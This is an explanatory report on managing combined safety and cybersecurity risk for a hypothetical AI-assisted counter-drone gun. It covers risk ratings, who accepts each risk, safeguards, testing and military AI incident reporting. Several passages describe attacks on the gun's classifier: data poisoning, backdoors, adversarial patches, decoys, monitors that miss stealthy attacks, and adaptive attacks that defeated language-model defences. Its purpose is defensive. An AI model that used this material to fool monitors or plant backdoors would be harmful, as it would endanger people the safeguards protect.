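Programs can also neglect findings that nobody disputes. One team found that a program had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the team used the same weaknesses to take control again. Officials told GAO that they had identified a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place.

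Later accounts suggest that the problem has lasted. *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity*, a GAO presentation (Chitikila, 2019), listed "Discounting results" and "Not understanding threat" among the challenges the Department had to overcome. A 2021 GAO follow-up examined five programs and found that three had awarded contracts without any cybersecurity requirements. If the gun's contract doesn't specify which attacks the gun has to withstand, the program has nothing to compare a test result with, and the result's importance becomes a matter of opinion.

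In *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) finds that people who assess systems for cybersecurity rarely understand the newest software, the threats to it, the mission and the approval rules all at once. She calls the result "compliance theater". Her evidence is qualitative, and she found no reliable data even on how long approvals take. But if she is right, an assessor may not see how a flaw in the truck's computer could lead to the death of a helicopter crew unless a safety engineer explains it.

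### A procedure for settling a dispute

The false tracks are a good test case for a procedure because the disagreement about them is over a single number.

1. Agree on the mishap. False tracks could lead the operator to consent to a shot at a helicopter or to ignore a real drone. These belong in separate entries, and the rest of this example concerns the helicopter.
2. Separate consequence from likelihood. The crew would die, so the mishap is Catastrophic, and neither group disputes that. When the testers called false tracks a nuisance, they meant that a tired operator is unlikely to make this mistake, which is a claim about likelihood.
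3. State the attacker's access. The enemy might fly cheap decoys past the site, or might break into the truck's computer and draw tracks on the display. The groups agree to consider decoys only.
4. Find the disputed input. The groups accept the existing figures for the classifier, the IFF check and the number of helicopters. They disagree only about how often a tired operator would wrongly consent.
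5. Test that input if possible.
6. Record any dissent that remains.

For the third step, the program can start from its existing Validated Online Lifecycle Threat assessment or an equivalent, because the Department of Defense expects cybersecurity controls to respond to specific threats named there. If both groups use that assessment to determine what access the enemy has, they will be analysing the same enemy. If it doesn't mention decoys or poisoned training data, the groups should ask the intelligence analysts to consider them.

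The fourth step requires a calculation. On the existing figures, the classifier and the IFF check would both fail by accident for an expected 0.005 helicopters over the gun's life. The groups multiply this number by the rate at which the operator wrongly consents, which is normally 1%. Suppose the testers think false tracks would raise this rate to 2%, while the safety engineers think they would raise it to 30%. As a worst case, both groups assume that the enemy keeps the operators tired throughout the gun's life.

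| Operator's rate of wrong consent | Mishap probability over the gun's life | Risk level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (rested) | 0.00005 | Serious |
| 2% (the testers' estimate) | 0.0001 | Serious |
| 20% | 0.001 | High |
| 30% (the safety engineers' estimate) | 0.0015 | High |

So the disagreement is about whether the rate is above or below 20%, which the program can test in a simulator. After hours of false tracks, operators would see 30 helicopters that the display labels as hostile drones and that don't answer the IFF query. If the rate is 2%, as the testers estimate, the chance of three or more wrong consents is only about 2%. If it is 30%, as the safety engineers estimate, the chance is over 99%. A result in between, such as five wrong consents, would suggest that both estimates are wrong and leave the risk level in doubt, so the program would need a longer test. The program should use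 several operators and not tell them what it is measuring.

Tests on real equipment need more care. GAO describes a case in which testers had only scanned a weapon system when safety concerns forced them to stop. A program should therefore assess the risk of the test itself before testers attack a gun that can fire.

Some inputs can't be tested, such as whether the enemy will attack at all. For these, the program can only check whether the analysts' range includes the break-even point.

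If the groups still disagree, the program should enter the higher rating for now and record the other beside it, along with each group's estimate, its evidence and what result would change its mind. The official who accepts the risk can then see how firm the rating is. The groups shouldn't average their ratings, because if one rates a mishap Remote and the other rates it Probable, the average is Occasional, which neither group believes.

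### Who accepts which risk

Under its instruction on engineering, the Department of Defense assigns each level of safety risk to a different official.

| Risk level | Who accepts it | User representative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | The component acquisition executive, usually a service's top acquisition official, or the defense acquisition executive above him | Must concur first |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs | Must concur first |
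| Medium or Low | The program manager | Takes part, but need not formally concur |

If several services share a program, these officials come from the service or agency that leads it.

A dispute over a risk level is therefore also a dispute over who has to accept the risk. Case 1 is Serious without the attack, so it goes to the program executive officer, but including the attack raises it to High, which the acquisition executive has to accept. The program manager also has a reason to prefer a Medium rating, because he could then accept the risk himself and keep to his schedule. This is another reason to record dissent where the manager can't quietly remove it.

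A single authorizing official decides whether to accept cybersecurity risk, whatever its level. According to the Department of Defense, this official must be a government employee and cannot delegate the decision. The official can downgrade or revoke the approval at any time. If the risk is High or Very High, the chief information officer of that service or agency must review the case and record whether they concur before the official decides. "High" is the top level for safety but the second-highest for cybersecurity.

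These cybersecurity rules date from 2022 and are changing. In September 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with five phases and continuous monitoring. It replaces the older framework, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. But in August 2026 Carroll still described the older framework's authorization to operate as a major obstacle, so the gun would probably still need an authorizing official's permission. One commentator told AFCEA, a defence communications association, that extending the new construct to older systems would depend on funding, which would matter if the gun received its tracks from an old radar.

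### Risks that nobody accepts, or that two officials accept

Neither official automatically sees what the other relies on. The Department of Defense requires a security authorization to include a security plan, an assessment report, plans for fixing known weaknesses, and the decision itself, but not a hazard analysis. Similarly, the hazard tracking system doesn't have to include security findings.

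Both officials can easily miss the same risk. Suppose a company that labels the gun's training pictures has poor security. The safety engineers leave sabotage out because they consider it a security matter. The authorizing official examines the truck's computer and its network links, but not the labelling company. Both officials approve the gun, although neither has accepted the risk that someone poisons the training data.

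Both officials may also accept a risk without either considering it properly. Suppose the truck's computer has a flaw that lets an intruder change a label and suppress the IFF reply. The authorizing official allows six months to fix it because the hazard record lists the IFF check and the operator as safeguards. The program executive officer accepts the safety risk as Serious because the authorizing official has approved the computer. Both have signed, but each relied on the other, and nobody has accepted the risk of a wrong shot during those six months.

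The rules on coordination don't fully prevent this. If delaying a fix would significantly affect a weapon's survivability, the Department of Defense requires acquisition offices to coordinate the decision with the sponsors of the weapon's requirements, the authorizing official and the cyber forces. The rule doesn't mention the official who accepted the safety risk.

Sometimes the approval process itself causes the delay. A former intelligence officer told Carroll he believed civilians had died because of software, while critical fixes were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO [authorization to operate] process". This is one person's account, but fixes to the gun's software could be delayed in the same way. If engineers retrain the classifier because it mislabels a type of helicopter, the old version stays in use until the authorizing official approves the new one. Someone should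 formally accept the higher safety risk until then, in line with the standard's rule on risks that turn out higher than expected.

The simplest remedy is a shared entry for any risk that involves both safety and security. Each official signs it and writes down what they assume about the other's decision, for example "the flaw will be fixed by 1 March". If an assumption stops being true, the acceptance that relied on it lapses and the program has to request it again. Current policy doesn't require this, but a program can add the requirement to its safety plan.

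The program should also check who represents the users. The safety and cybersecurity processes each have a "user representative", but these may be different people. The safety representative comes from a command and is at the same level as the official who accepts the risk, while the system's owner appoints the cybersecurity representative. Unless the two talk to each other, the soldiers who work beside the gun could have one representative who knows only about the wrong shots and another who knows only about the cyber break-ins.

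If the two officials disagree, either can in effect stop the gun by withholding approval, which isn't always the safe choice because it leaves the site undefended. According to the Department of Defense, its chief information security officer is responsible for presenting procedures to escalate disputes between cybersecurity and acquisition. Within one service, the dispute would presumably end with the head of that service's department, who is above both officials. The safety plan should name that person in advance and set a deadline, because otherwise the official willing to wait longer will usually win.

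### Classified findings in a shared record

All of this assumes that the officials and engineers are allowed to see the findings. According to Air Force guidance and defence officials cited by GAO, vulnerabilities in weapons already in use are typically classified at least Top Secret. Details of threats are even more restricted. Many of the contractor's safety engineers, who use the hazard tracking system every day, would not have the necessary clearance.

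Secrecy had already caused problems by 2018. Officials from one heavily connected weapon program told GAO they couldn't learn about vulnerabilities in the systems their weapon connects to. Pentagon staff who assessed weapons weren't allowed to tell other programs about specific vulnerabilities. If another weapon used the same classifier as the gun, the other weapon's engineers might never hear that testers had found a backdoor in it.

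Keeping the technical details of an attack in a restricted file, with only the effect in the main record, solves part of the problem, but someone has to work out what that effect is. A security tester working alone may not realise that suppressing an IFF reply removes a safeguard, so at least one safety engineer needs clearance to read the file and confirm that the main record is accurate. The official who accepts the risk and the user representative also need access, because nobody can sensibly accept a risk without knowing what it is. If one of them can't get access, the decision should go to someone who can.

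Even a change in rating can reveal a secret. If case 1 goes from Serious to High the week after a security test, anyone who can read the record will guess that the testers found a working attack. A program can make the link less obvious by changing ratings only on fixed dates, together with other updates. If a change is urgent, the program shouldn't delay it but can restrict access to the whole entry instead.

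A joint record also gathers many weaknesses in one place. Carroll warns of this danger in a proposal for software agents that would collect security assessments from across the government. The hazard tracking system for one gun is much smaller, but an enemy who stole both it and the restricted file would have a list of working attacks, ranked by how many people they could kill. The program should therefore store the two separately and give few people access to both.

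When risks remain, the Department of Defense requires the authorizing official to inform operators of the possible effects, but some weapon operators don't have clearance for information about threats or vulnerabilities. For the gun, an unclassified instruction could forbid operators to consent based on the label alone and require them to check the camera picture whenever a target doesn't answer the IFF query. They could follow it without knowing that a backdoor exists.

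## Choosing, testing and maintaining safeguards

The Department of Defense ranks procedures, such as telling operators to check the camera picture, last among its five kinds of safeguard, even though that instruction is cheap and quick. Here is how some possible safeguards for the gun fit into the department's ranking, from most to least preferred.

| Kind of safeguard | Example for the gun | Main drawback |
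| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the hazard by design | A net launcher replaces the gun | It may not stop a fast drone |
| Change the design | A mechanical stop keeps the barrel from pointing along a helicopter route | Enemy drones can use the route |
| Change the design | Adversarial training hardens the classifier | Ordinary accuracy may fall |
| Add engineered features | A separate airspace check, a second type of sensor, or an input monitor blocks the shot | A false alarm can let a drone through |
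| Add warning devices | An input monitor alerts the operator | He may have no time to react |
| Use procedures and training | The operator checks the camera picture | Haze or tiredness can defeat him |

In adversarial training, developers train the classifier on misleading pictures that they have generated and labelled correctly. An input monitor checks what the classifier receives and reacts if something looks wrong. The airspace check is a small separate computer that stores the day's routes for friendly aircraft and blocks any shot along them.

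Few programs could use the first option. Taking the classifier out of the gun wouldn't remove the hazard, because an operator with binoculars can also mistake a helicopter for a drone. To remove the hazard, the weapon would have to be incapable of bringing down a helicopter.

The ranking of safeguards can be misleading for learned components. Read literally, it places adversarial training, which changes the design, above the airspace check, which is an added device. But the check is far more effective for the gun, so engineers should trust a good estimate of each safeguard's effect over the ranking.

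### Hardening the classifier or adding a separate check

Suppose the program can either use adversarial training to halve the classifier's error rate under attack, or leave the classifier alone and add an airspace check that fails one time in 100.

| | Neither safeguard | Hardened classifier | Airspace check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier is wrong under attack | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| IFF check fails under attack | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
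| Operator wrongly consents under attack | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Airspace check fails | No check | No check | 0.01 |
| Conditional mishap probability | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.00025 |
| Risk level if an attack is assumed | High | High | Serious |
| Mishap probability from ordinary errors over the gun's life | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Risk level from ordinary errors | Serious | Serious | Medium |

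Hardening halves the conditional mishap probability, but the mishap is still Probable and the risk still High. Hardening alone would lower the risk to Serious only if it cut the classifier's error under attack to about 2%.

The airspace check divides the probability by 100 and also protects against accidents. The overall rating for case 1 becomes Serious rather than Medium because it has to include the attack. It would be Medium only if q, the chance that the gun meets an attacked track in its lifetime, were below 0.2%, but the analysts' range for q starts at 1%.

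The check also makes the rating less dependent on intelligence, because with it the risk is Serious even if the attack is certain. Hardening raises the break-even value of q from 3.8% to 7.6%, which is within the analysts' range of 1% to 10%, so the entry stays High.

An intruder in the truck's computer who can rewrite the label doesn't need to fool the classifier, so hardening the classifier doesn't stop this attack. If the intruder also suppresses the IFF reply, the operator is the only remaining safeguard and the conditional mishap probability is 0.05. The airspace check would reduce that to 0.0005, which is a Serious risk.

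This assumes the attacker can't reach the check. If the same break-in could switch it off, the risk would be High again. The check therefore shouldn't run on the truck's computer, use the truck's tracks or receive routes over its network. Instead, the check could read the barrel's direction from its own sensor, block firing through a wire to the trigger circuit, and get its routes from a card that an officer loads by hand, although an enemy could still bribe whoever prepares the card.

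The check's 1% failure rate also has to hold when the other safeguards have failed. A medical helicopter on an emergency flight may be missing from the day's routes, and its crew, in a hurry, may have forgotten to switch on the transponder. If the check failed in one in ten such cases, the risk from ordinary errors would be Serious again.

### Evidence on hardening and monitoring

A Naval Postgraduate School poster by Berzins, Barton and Kroll (2021), *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*, states that there is "no known effective defense against adversarial examples", but also announces a new defence that improves on all earlier ones. Both claims could be true, because the best available defence may still not be good enough for a weapon.

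Adversarial training is one of the better-tested defences, but it can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. With ordinary training, a network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures and 3.5% of attacked ones correctly. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked pictures to 45.8% but lowered it on unaltered ones to 87.3%.

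In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) later reached about 74% accuracy on attacked pictures from the same collection. The error rate of about 26% is close to the 25% assumed for the hardened classifier and far above the 2% the gun would need. These attacks also made tiny changes to digital pictures, so the figures don't show how a classifier would perform on a painted drone.

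The loss of ordinary accuracy matters more in case 2. If the classifier's ordinary errors more than doubled, as in Madry's test, the ordinary risk in case 1 would still be Serious. But in case 2 nothing else catches a missed drone, so doubling the misses would double the number of drones that get through.

Defences often do much worse against attackers who know about them. Ferreira and colleagues mention defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, as a way to make models more robust. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) had already presented attacks that defeated it every time.

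*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences for language models and found the same problem. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. These percentages don't apply to image classifiers, but a program that tests its classifier only with old attacks could be misled just as badly.

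The 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues with patches on car roofs are closer to the gun's case. As a defence, retraining the detector on pictures of the street made it better at finding cars both with and without a patch. But a simulated patch hid cars better when the attacker had designed it for the retrained detector, so the program should keep the current model file secret, even if an earlier version is public.

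Monitors have a similar weakness. Many flag inputs that differ from the training pictures, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that an input's familiarity doesn't reliably show whether it is safe. They recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions. They also warn that deliberate attacks are likely to fool general-purpose monitors. For example, seven monitors missed ud din and Ahmed's stealthy attack on a lane-keeping system.

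A second type of sensor is often a better choice, because the enemy has to fool both sensors at once. A thermal camera might detect a helicopter's hot engines even if the helicopter has a pattern that fools an ordinary camera. But the thermal camera won't help if one classifier combines both images and has learned to rely mostly on the ordinary one. Ferreira and colleagues also note that a second sensor can't fix errors caused by a familiar object with unfamiliar features, such as a helicopter with a load hanging under it.

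### How safeguards affect each other

Some measures help with both safety and security. If the truck checks a digital signature before loading the classifier, it will reject the file whether a bad connection damaged it or an enemy altered it. However, this check won't detect a backdoor that was in the model when the developers signed it.

Other safety measures depend on security. The airspace check's low failure rate holds only while intruders can't get into it. If a technician connects it to the truck's network to make updates easier, its safety rating stops being valid that day, even though the check still works.

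Safety and security measures can also conflict. For example, after the hijackings of 11 September 2001, airlines installed reinforced cockpit doors that pilots can lock from inside. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 used the lock to keep the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The door had an emergency code in case the pilots lost consciousness, but anyone in the cockpit could override it, so that a hijacker could not get in by forcing a crew member to reveal the code. The door worked as its designers intended, but they had assumed that the danger would come from outside the cockpit.

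European regulators then recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, partly because it meant opening the door more often, which created a security risk.

The gun's airspace check raises the same problem. If someone loads the wrong routes, the check could stop the gun from firing at a real drone, so the crew will want an override. But an operator who believes a false warning of a drone attack could use the override and shoot down a helicopter. The enemy would then defeat two safeguards with one deception, and the check's failure rate under attack could be far above 1%. A better override would need the agreement of a second person who can see the sky but not the truck's display.

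### Shutting down or continuing under suspected attack

Suppose a monitor reports that someone may be tampering with the classifier. Shutting the gun down protects helicopters but leaves the site open to drones. The enemy may even have set off the monitor to get the gun shut down, since triggering an alarm is easier than poisoning a classifier.

Continuing as before is no better if the alarm is real. A third option is to keep the gun running but remove the classifier's labels from the display. The operator would then identify targets from the camera picture, with the IFF and airspace checks still in place. A backdoor in the classifier could no longer mislead him, but he would work more slowly and miss some drones.

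False alarms can also let drones through. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 in 100 drones and blocks firing each time, the gun will fail to engage 1% of the drones it otherwise would have. A monitor that removes the label and leaves the decision to the operator would let fewer through but give less protection in case 1.

The program should decide in advance what the gun does after an alarm, because an operator who has only a few seconds can't weigh these risks. In peacetime, with many helicopters nearby and no known threat, it makes sense to stop firing. During a drone attack, when friendly aircraft have left the area, the gun should continue without labels. Engineers have to rate the risk in both conditions.

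### Fast patches and renewed safety approval

Security testers want to fix a weakness before an enemy uses it, but safety engineers want to test the fix before it is deployed, because a retrained classifier may make new mistakes. People can die if the fix is delayed or if it is deployed before it is tested.

A safeguard outside the classifier eases this conflict. Suppose a rushed patch made the classifier label every helicopter a hostile drone, while the other safeguards kept their ordinary failure rates. Without the airspace check, the mishap probability over the gun's life would be 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 5,000 = 0.05, a High risk. With the check, it would be 5 × 10⁻⁴, a Serious one. The operator might consent more often after seeing so many wrong labels, but program staff would probably notice such an obvious fault within days.

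The airspace check doesn't help with missed drones, so engineers should spend most of their limited testing time on case 2 before approving an urgent patch. They should also keep the previous version ready to reload, unless it contains the weakness that the patch fixes.

The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a May 2026 draft of the annual defense bill, would require the Department to update its directive on autonomous weapons within a year. The update would have to include procedures for fielding systems quickly after "material changes to software, models, data, or operational context". It would also have to cover risk reduction for weapons with temporary or conditional approval and set timelines for reviewing approved systems.

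### What a test must show before a rating falls

Until the program has shown that the airspace check is in place and works, the Serious rating is only a target risk, and the entry for case 1 should stay High.

The evidence should cover five points:

1. The check is installed in the version of the gun that soldiers will use. A test of a laboratory prototype isn't enough.
2. It blocks shots when everything else has failed. Testers can simulate a wrong label, a missing IFF reply and the operator's consent, then see whether the trigger circuit stays open. They don't need to fire the gun.
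3. Its failure rate is low enough even if the testers were lucky. For the risk to be Serious under an assumed attack, the check has to fail less than about 4% of the time. If it works in 74 fair trials out of 74, testers can be 95% confident that it meets this limit.
4. An attacker who knows how it works can't get past it. Testers need the design drawings, enough time, and permission to attack the check and the truck's computer together.
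5. It doesn't make another hazard worse. Engineers have to test how often it blocks shots at real drones, then update the rating for case 2.

The number of trials depends on which rating the program wants to lower. For ordinary errors to be rated Medium, the check must fail less than 2% of the time, and showing this takes 149 trials without a failure. Even a check that fails once in 100 times has about a 52% chance of failing at least once in the 74 trials needed for the 4% limit. The program should therefore decide before the test how many failures it will allow. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials for the 4% limit to 117.

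More trials can't make up for a failure on the fourth point. If one tester finds a way to switch the check off from the truck's computer, the 1% figure no longer applies to an enemy who can do the same, even if the check has passed 1,000 ordinary trials.

Testers have to design new attacks against the hardened classifier, since the old ones may fail only because developers trained it to resist them. The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose testers fool the old classifier in 10 of 20 attempts and the hardened one in 5 of 20. If hardening had no effect, a difference at least that large in the hardened classifier's favour would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

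Even if a test confirmed that improvement, the risk level in case 1 wouldn't change, because it is High at both 0.5 and 0.25. Hardening may still be worthwhile for case 2, if it helps the classifier find painted drones and doesn't cause too many ordinary misses. The program should test those two effects before it pays for a larger test on helicopters.

### Events that reopen the assessment

Even after the gun passes its tests, some events require another look at its ratings, and the safety plan can list them.

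| Event | What it could change | What engineers should check first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers retrain the classifier | All of its error rates | Wrong labels on helicopters and missed drones, with and without attacks |
| The program adds a sensor | Accuracy and the ways an attacker can get in | Whether the sensor shares a computer with an existing safeguard |
| Someone publishes an attack on a similar classifier | The error rate under attack | Whether the new rate would change the risk level |
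| The gun moves to another site | The number of helicopters, the weather and the enemy | Whether the old figures still apply |
| Intelligence analysts revise the threat | The value of q | Whether the rating still depends on q |
| The airspace check blocks a shot at a helicopter | Every failure rate in case 1 | Why three safeguards failed together |

Moving the gun can change a risk rating even if the gun works exactly as before. With the airspace check, the risk from ordinary errors is Medium if the gun tracks 5,000 helicopters over its life, but it would be Serious at a busier base where the gun would track 10,000.

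The Department's list of changes to watch leaves out new enemy techniques, but its rules on risk acceptance partly cover them. An official must accept a revised risk when "experience with similar systems or other sources" shows that the old rating was wrong. A published attack on a similar classifier could clearly be such a source.

The Department suggests that safety staff take part in configuration control, the process for approving changes to a weapon, so that they hear about those changes. That process doesn't cover new attacks described in research papers, so the safety plan should name a security tester to follow new research and tell the safety engineers about relevant attacks.

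Engineers can save time by working out beforehand which findings would change the risk rating. Suppose the gun has both the hardened classifier and the airspace check, and a new attack raises the classifier's error from 0.25 back to 0.5. The conditional mishap probability rises from 0.000125 to 0.00025, and the risk stays Serious. If someone instead finds a way to make the airspace check fail one time in ten, the probability rises to 0.00125 even with the classifier's error still at 0.25. That finding is far more urgent because it raises the risk to High.

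A blocked shot at a helicopter would be the most important warning. At their ordinary failure rates, the classifier, the IFF check and the operator should all fail together about 0.002 times over the lives of all 40 guns, so even one blocked shot would strongly suggest an attack, or an accidental cause that defeats several safeguards at once. The gun should record every blocked shot, and the program should investigate each one as if the helicopter had been lost.

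### Incident reporting for military AI

Other programs could learn from that blocked shot only if they heard about it. In its May draft, the House Armed Services Committee proposed a single program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, no existing federal program does this comprehensively.

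Under the draft, an incident would include any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside approved limits or seriously degrades a mission. Near misses that could foreseeably have caused significant harm would also count, so the blocked shot should qualify. A vulnerability would be an exploitable weakness that could, for example, create a safety risk. A backdoor in the gun's classifier would therefore be reportable before anyone had used it.

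This would bring accidents and attacks into one system and largely avoid the argument over what "unintentional" means. If a poisoned classifier led to the loss of a helicopter, someone might argue that the harm was intended and so wasn't an incident, but the poisoning would be a vulnerability either way.

A designated official would sort reports by whether they need a local, program-level or Department-wide response. For a Department-wide response, the program would need a written plan for correcting the problem and would have to confirm that the plan's safeguards were in place before the system could continue in operational use. If 40 guns shared a backdoor, all 40 sites might lose their defence until the fix was ready, unless the official accepted a quicker measure, such as running the guns without labels.

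The draft would protect service members, civilian employees and contractors who report in good faith. In its alert, Wiley Rein points out that this protection may be weaker than it looks, because it rules out punishment only "on the basis of that report alone". The firm also finds it unclear who would have to report, and notes that the draft doesn't define "harm". Contractors might respond by showing the government fewer unfinished models, which would make it harder to find problems early.

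The proposal is not yet law. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists the reporting program among that version's provisions. On 14 July, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill.

Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators have since been working on a combined text. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers still trying to add restrictions on chip exports to the final bill. It is unclear whether the reporting program will survive these negotiations. If Congress doesn't finish the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, lawmakers will have to reintroduce it.

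A program can start collecting the same information without the law. The gun's safety plan could use the draft's definitions of incidents and vulnerabilities, require reports of near misses, and send each report to both the safety engineers and the security testers.
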